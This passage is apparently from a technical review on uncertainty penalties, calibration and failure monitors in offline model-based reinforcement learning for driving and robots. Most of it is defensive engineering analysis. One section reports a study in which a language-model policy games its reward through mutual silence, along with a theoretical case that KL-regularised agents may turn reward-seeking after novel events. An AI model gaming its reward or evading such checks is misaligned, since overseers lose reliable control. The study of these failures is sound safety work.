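They also ran a control experiment that studies of uncertainty penalties could copy. They recorded how rollout lengths changed during uncertainty-based training, then trained a new model with the same sequence of lengths and no uncertainty check. The difference in accuracy between the two models was no larger than the variation between seeds, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. Uncertainty was only a convenient way to find a good schedule.

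*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports an independent test with less favourable results. Singh rebuilt Li and colleagues' dynamics model, trained it on the 200 seconds of walking data they had released, and tested policies in a separate physics simulation of the robot. Policies trained without a penalty on three rebuilt models earned imagined returns of 3.79 to 5.13 but fell in every test episode. A policy trained with the penalty on the released model earned an imagined return of only 2.07 but fell in 10% of episodes. This matches the pattern in the driving study, though the released model had also learned from far more data than the rebuilt ones.

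Singh then added the penalty to a rebuilt model with the same small dataset and trained two policies. One stood still and the other fell in every episode. The recordings contained no falls, so the model had no examples of falling to learn from. As with HalfCheetah, the penalty didn't make up for the lack of relevant states in the data.

The audit also found two ways a test can mislead. The first is scoring policies by the training reward. Among nine versions of the released model, the two most damaged by compression produced policies that never moved, yet these ranked third and fourth on that reward because they never fell. Singh replaced it with a score for following the speed command, on which standing still gets 0.069 and Li and colleagues' own policy gets 0.942. The driving study's success measure avoids this problem because a stationary car never reaches the end of the road.

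A model's prediction accuracy may not show whether the policy it produces will work. Singh made 18 slightly retrained copies of the released model. All 18 predicted the robot's state more accurately than the original one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Comparing a trusted policy's behaviour inside each copy with its behaviour in the physics simulation ranked the copies much better. However, this comparison may only measure how far a copy had moved from the model that the trusted policy came from, and a team building its first system may not have a trusted policy.

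### Comparisons that a credible test needs

1. Train the same policy with and without the penalty in the same dynamics model, and tune the rollout length and other settings separately for each. Report predicted cost, uncertainty and actual cost for both.
2. Replace the uncertainty cost with a simple cost on hard steering and braking that has the same average size. If this works equally well, the penalty helps by discouraging extreme actions, and the uncertainty estimate adds nothing.
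3. Include behaviour cloning, a policy that takes no action and a policy that stops. If either of the last two scores well, change the score before comparing anything else.
4. Test several penalty weights, including zero and one that is clearly too large, and show actual performance next to the gap between predicted and actual return.
5. Test a driving policy in both replayed and interactive traffic, with other cars whose policies come from a different training method. Add emergencies such as sudden braking, and vary the distances and speeds so that each gives a failure rate.
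6. Remove part of the training data, such as the most congested segment, then retrain the dynamics model and the policy. The penalised policy should get worse gradually or become more cautious, and a sudden collapse means that its success depends on data that a new road may not provide.
7. Use several seeds and count the test cases that are really independent. Singh found that 3,200 overlapping trajectories in an early analysis came from only four separate stretches of walking. Cars that enter Interstate 80 seconds apart share the same traffic, so error estimates should resample blocks of time instead of single cars.

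## How the safeguard fails

An uncertainty penalty works when the dynamics model's large errors come with high uncertainty, and it can fail wherever they don't. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate only indicates how well the recordings support a prediction, not whether the policy can achieve the predicted outcome or whether that outcome is good.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between models is only part of their error. If N models predict μ₁ to μ_N, with average μ̄, and the true outcome is y, then

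$$\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The penalty depends only on how much the models disagree, so it misses errors they share. Suppose a swerve moves the car 5 metres to the left, and five models predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 metres. Their average squared error is about 9, and their disagreement accounts for only 0.004 of that. Models trained on the same recordings have the same gaps in their data, and if they also have the same architecture, they tend to fill those gaps in similar ways. Dropout copies also share most of their weights. Adding more models makes the measure of disagreement more precise but doesn't reduce the shared error.

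Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this effect in Li and colleagues' released model of the ANYmal D robot. If the predictions were well calibrated and the errors normally distributed, 68% of errors would lie within one predicted standard deviation. Only 16% did after one step, and 4.6% over 100-step rollouts. Disagreement still ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps.

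Part of the shortfall comes from the ensemble's design. The five members share a base that contains 89% of each one's parameters. All five also start each step from the same averaged prediction, so their disagreement at step 100 reflects the uncertainty of a single step, while the error has built up over all 100. When Singh ran each member on its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. Five fully separate models, run the same way, reached 60%, although on only four independent test trajectories. MPUR also gives all its dropout copies the same predicted history, so its uncertainty cost probably misses accumulated error too.

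A single larger penalty weight can't correct the disagreement, because the factor by which it is too small changes with rollout length. To get 68% of errors within one standard deviation, Singh had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. Using a separate multiplier for each rollout length achieved this on the released model. But only 84% of errors then lay within two standard deviations, where 95% should, so very large errors were still more common than predicted. The multipliers often failed on episodes that Singh's own models had not trained on. Singh trained no policies in this study, so it doesn't show how much the miscalibration would harm one.

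MPUR's scaling doesn't solve this problem because it compares uncertainty with its usual level at each step, not with the actual error. A builder can instead fit multipliers to errors on held-out recordings. *UNIQ* (2026) makes a related correction to the uncertainty of value estimates, because the scale of an ensemble's spread differs between tasks.

Far from the training data, model disagreement can also fail to rank predictions by their error. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared disagreement with prediction error for five models of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained on the task and 0.027 when they were random. Adding a score for distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for these models but made it slightly worse for two other types of model, so a builder should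 recheck any such correction on each new architecture.

Berger and colleagues found a worse pattern in the recurrent state-space model, the design behind the Dreamer family of world models. It compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. The researchers started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, decoded the predicted body positions, and compared them with the positions from a simulation of the same actions. From unfamiliar states, uncertainty began high but soon fell to the level of familiar ones, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing.

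The model's internal state may drift towards regions that the training data cover well, even when the real robot is doing something else. A driving model with this problem might predict that a car at forty degrees to its lane will be back in ordinary traffic a second later. An uncertainty penalty would then discourage only the first few steps of the swerve. The robot model also systematically overestimated reward in these rollouts, probably because the familiar regions mostly contained successful behaviour. The evidence for the drift is qualitative, but the growing gap between uncertainty and error was measured.

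*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a partial theoretical answer, proving that under certain conditions ensemble disagreement stays above zero away from the training data. But for the penalty to work, disagreement must also be large where the model's error is large. The theorem can't help when the model wrongly predicts a return to states near the training data, because disagreement is correctly low for those states.

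The most useful remedies are training models separately, keeping rollouts short and comparing error with uncertainty at every step. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix the drift, and that the model's internal state needs a different structure. Until someone shows that such a change works, anyone building with this type of model shouldn't treat falling uncertainty late in a rollout as a good sign.

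### Training that finds the estimate's blind spots

An uncertainty measure that misses only 1% of bad predictions can still be unreliable, because the policy does not encounter predictions at random. Training searches for actions with low policy cost and low uncertainty. If the model predicts a low policy cost for a thousand harmful swerves and the penalty catches 990 of them, training favours the ten it misses.

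The penalised cost is a learned objective with errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers flawed rewards as well as flawed models, so adding a penalty doesn't rule out exploitation. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, uncertainty measures ranked the model's errors less well on HalfCheetah after policies had exploited the model without any penalty. Training a policy to minimise the penalty could weaken the ranking further.

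Research on learned rewards shows more clearly how harder optimisation does damage. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained a network on human or simulated preferences to score robot behaviour, then used it to plan. At every step, the planner varied a cloned policy's plan to get 256 candidates, scored each over 20 steps, and executed the first action of their weighted average. Harder search put more weight on the highest-scoring candidates. The planner used the true simulator, so errors in a dynamics model couldn't affect the result.

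Harder search lowered the true return by up to 76%, even though the scorer matched 75% to 97% of held-out preference labels. In a drawer-opening task, the cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but hard search with a scorer trained on human labels failed to open it in all 20. In HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer and raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward.

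Bakshi and Bose also prove how far the planner's score can mislead it. Let σ_e be the standard deviation of the scoring error over N candidates, and let w_i be candidate i's weight relative to equal weighting. Then

$$|\text{true gain}-\text{predicted gain}|\le\sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}.$$

Choosing the single best of 256 candidates gives s ≈ 16. If σ_e is 0.3 and the chosen plan scores 3 points above average, its true advantage could be anywhere from −1.8 to 7.8. With equal weights, s = 0, so errors in the score can't affect the choice of plan, but the score can't improve that choice either.

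The experiments concern reward scorers, not uncertainty estimates, but the inequality holds for any score, including a predicted return minus an uncertainty penalty. It implies that a penalty helps a planner only if it makes the score more accurate across the candidates being compared. The formula doesn't apply directly to MPUR, which trains by gradient descent instead of weighting a fixed set of candidates, but MPUR's training selects for favourable errors in much the same way.

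A separate ensemble can test whether a policy has learned to exploit the uncertainty estimate:

1. Train new dynamics models from different random starting weights, preferably with a different architecture and without a shared base. Don't use them to train the policy or to choose its settings.
2. Roll out the policy in its original dynamics model, and compute the uncertainty of each step with both the original measure and the new ensemble. Scale each by its normal level on held-out recordings.
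3. Do the same for rollouts that use the recorded drivers' actions.
4. Compare the ratio of new to original uncertainty between the two sets of rollouts, separately at each step.

For example, the new ensemble's uncertainty might average 1.1 times the original's on the drivers' actions and 6 times on the policy's. That would be strong evidence that the policy had learned actions whose uncertainty the original measure underestimates. Fresh dropout masks don't provide an independent test, because the policy trained against the same weights.

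A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence, because gaps in the recordings can affect both ensembles. The test also loses its value if a builder keeps adjusting the policy until it passes, because the policy is then being optimised against the new ensemble too.

The obvious remedy is to stop training the policy when the two uncertainties begin to separate. For planning, Bakshi and Bose derive a rule that uses the estimated size of the scoring error to limit how hard the planner searches. They estimated that error from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates. The rule kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return on two robot-arm tasks, but it was too cautious where search would have helped. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. The equivalent for a dynamics model is to collect real outcomes for the policy's own actions, which is impossible with fixed recordings.

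### Calibration that doesn't transfer to the new policy

Uncertainty estimates that are accurate on held-out recordings can still be wrong for the trained policy, which takes a different mix of actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this problem and tested a correction. They start from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a range for its next one. The basic version computes the model's errors on calibration data it didn't train on, finds the value that 90% of them stay below, and draws a region of that size around each new prediction. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the region contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average.

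Suppose that 90% of recorded steering actions are gentle, with prediction errors below 1 metre, and 10% are hard, with errors spread evenly between 1 and 3 metres. The limit that covers 90% of errors is then 1 metre. If a new policy steers hard half the time, that limit covers only 50% of its errors, even though the model and the physics are unchanged.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects the mix. It gives each calibration case the weight

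$$w(s,a)=\frac{\text{how often the new policy meets }(s,a)}{\text{how often the recordings contain }(s,a)}.$$

In the example, gentle actions get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and hard ones 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each kind then makes up half of the weighted errors, and the 90% limit rises to 2.6 metres.

The ratio has one factor for how often the new policy reaches a state and another for how often it chooses the action there. For a single decision from recorded states, only the action factor matters. Later in a drive, the policy's earlier actions have also changed which states it reaches, so both factors matter.

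A builder usually can't calculate the ratio for human drivers, but can estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from recorded ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a pair probability h of coming from the new policy, the pair's weight is h/(1 − h), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. This method doesn't require the outcomes of the new policy's actions, which is a great advantage when trying them would be dangerous.

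Mittal and Gupta tested the method on 192 one-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding. They used a released DINO-WM model, unchanged, as the predictor. They then resampled the same transitions so that the calibration data favoured small movements and the test data favoured large ones. Movement size correlated with the model's error at 0.80, so this shift made the test cases harder to predict.

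| Distance between calibration and test mix | Ordinary coverage | With learned weights | With weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The distance is total variation, and the target coverage is 90% throughout. Under the strongest shift, the ordinary regions contained the true outcome only 55.0% of the time. Weights learned by the classifier restored coverage to 90.9%, almost matching the 91.0% from exact weights. The classifier's task was easy, however, because Mittal and Gupta defined the shift by movement size alone and gave the classifier that one number. Estimating the ratio for images of traffic would be much harder.

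Reweighting also reduces the amount of useful data. The last column gives the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few cases have most of the weight. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 under the strongest shift but lowered coverage to 83.8%, because the capped weights no longer matched the test mix. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage is at least 90% minus the total variation distance between the true mix and the mix the weights represent.

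The method needs overlap, meaning that every state-action pair the new policy meets must have some chance of appearing in the recordings. If no driver ever swerved hard, the recordings contain no error to reweight, and the ratio would require division by zero. When overlap is poor but not absent, the correct weights can become so large that the 90% region is infinite, which correctly indicates that the data can't support a limit. A classifier can hide this problem. Mittal and Gupta restrict its output to between 0.05 and 0.95, so the weight can't exceed 19, even for an action that never appears in the recordings.

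This study shows how much a change in actions can worsen calibration, but it doesn't measure how much a typical new policy would. It simulated the change by resampling and never ran a new policy on the robot. Its guarantee covers an average over single steps, not every situation or a whole rollout. The guarantee also assumes that the same action in the same state has the same distribution of outcomes as before.

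The normal range of the uncertainty cost and any error multipliers should be recomputed on held-out recordings weighted to match the trained policy's behaviour. A simple first check is to split the recordings by action size. If coverage is 90% overall but far lower for hard braking, a policy that brakes hard more often needs a new calibration.

### Outcomes the policy doesn't control

A dynamics model can be sensitive to actions and still predict the wrong consequences. Suppose half of all drivers let others merge, and they signal this with a wave that the rendered images leave out. If the recorded drivers merged only in front of people who waved, the model would learn that merging makes the car behind slow down, because that happened after every recorded merge. The policy can't see the wave, so only half of the drivers it merges in front of would let it in.

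An uncertainty penalty doesn't catch this error, because every model in an ensemble would make the same confident prediction. More recordings of the same kind would only strengthen the false pattern. Adding the missing signal to the state would fix it, as would adding recordings in which drivers merged regardless of that signal. If neither is possible, a builder can test merges in replayed traffic, where no car yields. An interactive test with learned driver models may repeat the error, since those models were trained on the same examples of cars yielding.

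Vakalis shows that a model can represent the current state well and still get the effects of actions badly wrong. The test ran pairs of slightly different action sequences from the same state, in both the simulator and the model, and compared the resulting changes in a simulated robot's speed after five steps. Speed could be read from the encoded state in all three copies of LeWorldModel tested, but their predictions of how the actions would change it were worse than predicting no effect. A general accuracy score would have missed this fault, because the overall change in the model's internal features had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. Five models of another type greatly underestimated the effect instead.

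A planner can also err by counting on lucky outcomes, even when the model predicts every probability correctly. Villaflor (2024), in *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving*, gives an example with two actions. The first earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second earns 6 or 4. The second is better on average (5 against 0) and in the worst case. But a planner that searches over actions and outcomes together picks the first because it could earn 10. The planner treats the outcome as something it can choose, an error Villaflor calls optimism bias.

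Villaflor tested this in a simulation where the car ahead brakes hard half the time and speeds away otherwise, with no advance sign of which. The training data came from about 100,000 steps by controllers of varying aggressiveness. One method, Decision Transformer, takes a target return as input and outputs the action most likely to achieve it. When given the highest recorded return as its target, it crashed every time the lead car braked. When given the best controller's average return, it never crashed but drove too cautiously when the road was clear.

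Villaflor's own method, SPLT, trains separate models for the policy and for the rest of the world. Each has a latent variable with at most 16 values, which stand for different ways of driving and different responses from traffic. The planner predicts the return R_ij for every combination of driving style i and traffic response j, up to 256 in total, and chooses

$$\max_i\,\min_j\,R_{ij}.$$

In the two-action example, the worst outcomes are −10 and 4, so this rule picks the second action. In the braking simulation, SPLT never crashed and earned an average return of 78.5, close to the best recorded controller's 78.6. On a standard town-driving test, it completed 99.7% of routes, compared with 97.7% for behaviour cloning and 87.0% for Trajectory Transformer, which searches over actions and outcomes together.

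A planner that prepares for the worst response without weighing how likely it is may give up a large benefit to avoid a very rare problem. It also can't account for traffic that the state leaves out. On a harder benchmark, SPLT scored 52.4, against 84.6 for the controller that had supplied its training data. Many of SPLT's failures involved vehicles approaching from the side or from behind, which it could hardly anticipate from its limited inputs.

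MPUR mostly avoids optimism bias because it draws the latent variable from the prior, independently of the action, and trains on many draws. The policy therefore learns to lower the average cost over traffic responses and can't select a favourable one. This protection disappears if a builder optimises the latent variable together with the actions, or reuses so few draws that the policy can adapt to them. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty doesn't restore the protection, because the recordings may cover both the lucky and the unlucky outcome well.

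### Familiar bad driving and unfamiliar good driving

The uncertainty cost measures how familiar a situation is, regardless of whether it is good. If many recorded drivers follow the car ahead too closely, the model predicts close following accurately and the penalty for it is near zero, so only the policy cost can discourage it.

Recordings of bad behaviour can be useful. Villaflor's driving data deliberately included controllers that were too aggressive and sometimes crashed, which gives a dynamics model the examples of failure that Singh's walking data lacked. But crash data also make crashes more familiar to the model, which lowers the uncertainty penalty for driving towards one. A builder who adds crash data should check that the policy cost is high enough to prevent crashes without the uncertainty penalty.

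According to Villaflor, uncertainty-penalty methods also often fail to recover an expert's performance even when the data include the expert's recordings. In three simulated walking and running tasks with a mixture of expert and mediocre recordings, MOPO scored 63.3, 23.7 and 44.6, where 100 is the level of a fully trained policy. Villaflor mainly blames poor uncertainty estimates. Bad value estimates at the ends of short rollouts could also contribute, and the penalty doesn't favour the expert's actions over other familiar ones.

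Villaflor's remedy is to weight recorded actions by quality. An action's advantage A is how much its expected return exceeds the average in that state, and its weight in imitation is proportional to exp(A/α), where α controls how selective the method is. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with an advantage of −1. Villaflor trained a policy this way on the recordings, then continued training it with the same weighting inside a penalised dynamics model.

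On the three mixed expert datasets, the full method scored 104.8, 79.1 and 86.2. Most of the improvement over MOPO came from the weighting, since the policies already scored 104.7, 75.1 and 81.8 before the dynamics model was used. The model helped more on recordings collected throughout another policy's training, where it raised one score from 30.1 to 72.6 and another from 16.9 to 61.9. This approach suits a builder who can judge the quality of recorded actions, which for Interstate 80 would again require a reliable policy cost.

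The penalty can also make the opposite error and discourage good actions because they are rare, as in the earlier emergency-braking calculation. The penalty has some basis there, because Mittal and Gupta's robot data show that larger movements can have much larger prediction errors. But an emergency stop may still be far better than a collision, even if the model predicts the collision more accurately.

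Lowering the penalty weight would penalise such actions less, but it would also weaken protection against harmful swerves. A more targeted remedy is to add examples of the necessary manoeuvres, from a test track or a trusted simulator, and retrain the dynamics model. The builder can then list situations that require an extreme action and compare the total loss for that action with the total loss for carrying on. If carrying on has the lower loss in any of them, the objective needs to change, however well the policy performs on average.

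### Staying close to an imitator

Some methods keep a policy close to an imitation of trusted behaviour instead of penalising uncertainty about the environment. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this can fail even with an ideal imitator. Their subject is the KL penalty common in training language models, where a base policy β imitates text written by people and a new policy π earns reward while paying for

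$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

The penalty is large when the new policy often chooses actions that the base policy would rarely choose. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under this penalty is proportional to β(a)·exp(R(a)/b), where β is the base policy, R is the reward and b is the weight of the penalty. So an action with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

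An imitator rarely assigns an action exactly zero probability, though. Suppose the trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because the data don't rule it out. If the action's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's and b = 0.1, the formula multiplies its relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The new policy then takes the action about 96% of the time. Its divergence is only about 6.4 from the imitator but infinite from the trusted person.

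Cohen and colleagues prove that more data doesn't reliably fix this. They consider an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the recorded behaviour and favours short ones. For each explanation, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour instead. The recordings fit both equally well because the event hasn't happened yet.

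If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives the version that switches at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the version that doesn't. A policy that switches therefore has a total divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. Simple unprecedented events become harder to find as the training data grows, but only extremely slowly.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. A policy played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a limit on its total divergence from Mixtral's predictions. The trained teacher often said nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to earn that amount. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral also predicted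 more silence. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher in 85% to 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern, but it doesn't test the full theorem, which concerns an imitator that nobody can compute.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to an uncertainty penalty. In the KL case, an uncertain imitator spreads some probability over unfamiliar actions, which lowers the penalty for taking them, whereas in MPUR uncertainty raises the penalty. MPER also differs from the KL case because it measures distance from the recorded trajectory, not from a learned imitator.

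Here too, a policy can incur a large penalty once and little afterwards. Suppose entering a strange but predictable situation, such as standing still on the hard shoulder, adds a total uncertainty penalty of 3 over a few steps. If the policy cost there is 0.2 lower per step, the reduction offsets the penalty after 15 steps. Once the car is stationary, the model may predict its next state very accurately, so the uncertainty penalty gives the policy no incentive to leave. Average uncertainty per step would be lower in a longer rollout, although the behaviour would be no better. A builder should therefore examine the total uncertainty and its distribution over the steps.

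Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy more closely resembles an uncertainty penalty. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible explanation of the demonstrator, rather than averaging over the explanations. If two explanations give braking probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and accelerating 0.1 and 0.4, the cautious imitator brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible explanations, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator.

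Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale. An ensemble is the obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations. If every member assigns too high a probability to the same action, the lowest of those probabilities is still too high. An ensemble of dynamics models fails in the same way when its members share an overconfident error.

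| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Models share an error and agree | Error grows along a rollout while uncertainty stays flat or falls | Compare error with uncertainty at each step on held-out recordings, separately for rare actions |
| Training exploits the uncertainty estimate | The policy's actions look familiar to the original measure but not to a new one | Score the policy's rollouts and the recorded actions with a held-out ensemble |
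| Calibration doesn't fit the new policy | Coverage is good overall but poor for the actions the policy takes more often | Reweight held-out errors to the policy's mix, and check overlap and effective sample size |
| The policy relies on reactions or luck | Low predicted cost depends on other drivers yielding or on one favourable outcome | Hold the action fixed, vary the traffic's response, and include cars that don't yield |
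| Familiarity stands in for quality | The policy copies bad habits or avoids hard braking | Compare total costs for known good and bad manoeuvres, including emergencies |
| Closeness is cheap after one departure | A brief peak in the penalty comes before long, odd behaviour at little cost | Plot the penalty by step, report its total, and inspect what follows the peak |

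## Handling unfamiliar situations once the policy is in use

The uncertainty penalty acts only during training. The finished policy is an ordinary network that turns the current state into an action without estimating uncertainty about the environment. MPUR's policy does output a standard deviation with each action, but this only sets how random the action is. If the road is icy or a camera fails, the policy still outputs an action and gives no warning. Training with the penalty also makes the policy favour familiar actions, which doesn't help when every available action is unfamiliar.

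A builder has four options, roughly in order of cost:

1. Monitor uncertainty while the policy acts, and raise an alarm when it is high.
2. Plan again at every step, with the uncertainty cost included.
3. Hand over to a fallback controller or a person.
4. Collect the new cases and retrain.

### What to monitor

The simplest monitor keeps the dynamics model running alongside the policy. At each decision, it computes U for the chosen action the same way as in training. With ten dropout masks, predicting one step ahead takes ten runs of the model.

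A monitor can also work without a dynamics model. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a network on successful robot runs to transform each observation into Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to give an unusually large noise vector, so the vector's squared length is used as the alarm score. Training on successes alone is practical because failures vary so much. For example, one policy that places a square on a peg failed in six ways.

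Both monitors can miss a change in how the world responds to actions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed, probably because the positions and steering commands were all familiar. But the difference between the predicted and observed next states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

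Observed error is easy to compute and complements disagreement well, but it appears only after a prediction has gone wrong. In traffic, it also rises whenever another driver does something unexpected. A builder should therefore compare the observed state with predictions from many draws of the latent variable, and raise an alarm only if the state lies outside the normal spread of those predictions.

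Some unfamiliar situations, such as a change in the background, are harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second check, in which a vision-language model discards anomalies that don't threaten the task. Such a model may be too slow for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Even a false-alarm rate that sounds low can make an alarm unusable when decisions are frequent. At 10 decisions a second, a car makes 36,000 an hour. If 0.1% of ordinary decisions trigger an alarm, that is 36 false alarms an hour. If real emergencies occur once in 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each emergency, and a person would soon stop responding.

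One false alarm in ten hours would require a rate of 1 in 360,000 time steps. The Interstate 80 test set is too small to verify that rate, because it holds only about 5.6 hours of driving, summed across cars that were often in the same traffic.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems and detects others later. Suppose uncertainty rises by one standard deviation every half second as a car approaches an unfamiliar junction. Moving the threshold from 3 to 5 standard deviations delays the alarm by a second, or 30 metres at 30 metres per second. Requiring three high readings in a row delays it by only 0.2 seconds. This removes isolated false alarms, but not those caused by several seconds of unusual, harmless traffic.

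Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured this trade-off for a simulated car that had to stay out of a region missing from its training data. Their calibrated threshold correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising it by 0.3 increased the figure for safe states to 98% but cut the figure for unsafe states to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 made the filter more cautious, which cut the figure for safe states to 85% and raised the figure for unsafe states only to 96%.

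Conformal prediction can limit the rate of false alarms per run instead of per decision. The builder records the highest score in each of N successful runs and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α per run, the threshold is the value at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 runs and α = 5%, so the threshold is the highest score in any of them. A limit of 1% would need at least 99 runs.

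An average Interstate 80 drive lasts about 36 seconds, so limiting false alarms to 5% of drives still allows about five drives with a false alarm per hour of driving. The limit holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that unseen tasks may not. Calibration runs should come from the policy itself, because a threshold set on human driving may not suit it.

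This procedure puts no limit on missed failures. A builder therefore also needs a test set of failures, and should report the share of failures detected, the detection delay and the false-alarm rate together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector raising an alarm at the start of every run has an excellent detection time but is useless.

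### Replanning at every step

An alarm alone doesn't provide a better action, but a planner can search for one by trying different action sequences in the dynamics model and choosing the sequence with the lowest C + λU. Sobal and colleagues found this too slow to be practical for traffic images, but other forms of uncertainty-aware planning are possible.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, plan with an ensemble of imitation models instead of a dynamics model. Given the scene x, each model k assigns a probability density q_k(y | x) to a plan y, which is a sequence of future positions. The density is high if an expert would probably drive that way. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), uses gradient ascent to find

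$$y^*=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\text{goal}\mid y)\Big].$$

The second term favours plans that end near the goal. Suppose three models score a sharp left turn at −1, −9 and −8, and a gentle right turn at −3, −3 and −4. A planner that used only the first model would turn left. RIP compares each turn's worst score, −9 for the left and −4 for the right, and turns right. A second version averages the scores and would also turn right here.

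Filos and colleagues trained the models on driving in one simulated town and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of road. These are the success rates:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One imitation model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| RIP, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| RIP, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

RIP did better on every kind of road, although the standard errors are often above 10 points. It still failed on most roundabouts. A planner always returns its best-scoring plan, even when that plan is poor, so it also needs a cutoff for rejecting all of them.

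RIP uses the variance of log q_k across the models as its alarm score. The researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the scores four seconds before each crash. RIP's variance was a useful warning, while the single model's likelihood was not. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 120 metres in four seconds. It needs 75 metres to stop at the braking rate used earlier, which leaves 1.5 seconds to react.

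Choosing from 64 stored plans made RIP 20 times faster and worked as well in familiar scenes, but the stored plans were not useful in unfamiliar ones, where replanning matters most. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* instead starts planning in a learned world model only when the driving policy begins to fail, and reports consistent recovery on two driving benchmarks. Waiting until then saves computation during ordinary driving, but the method depends on detecting the failure early enough to plan.

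### Learning when to hand over control

*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) switches to another controller when the policy is uncertain about its action. The method runs the policy network several times with different dropout masks and uses the spread of the actions to measure epistemic uncertainty. A second output estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the method adds the two. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a model predictive controller takes over. This controller repeatedly optimises a short sequence of actions using equations for the system's motion.

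They learn the threshold by trial and error in simulation:

1. Draw several candidate thresholds from a normal distribution.
2. For each one, run the policy until a disturbance occurs, then hand over as soon as uncertainty exceeds the threshold.
3. Give one point for every step after the disturbance in which the policy keeps control, plus T points if the task of T steps succeeds.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the best-scoring thresholds, and repeat.

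Without the points for keeping control, the best threshold would be zero, because the expert controller nearly always does better. But those points reward waiting. If T = 200, handing over at the moment of the disturbance scores 200, and handing over successfully ten steps later scores 210. The search therefore favours the latest handover that still works, which leaves little margin for a worse disturbance. The published algorithm also checks the threshold only after the disturbance, so false alarms in ordinary operation don't lower the score. A builder should subtract points for both false alarms and recoveries that nearly fail.

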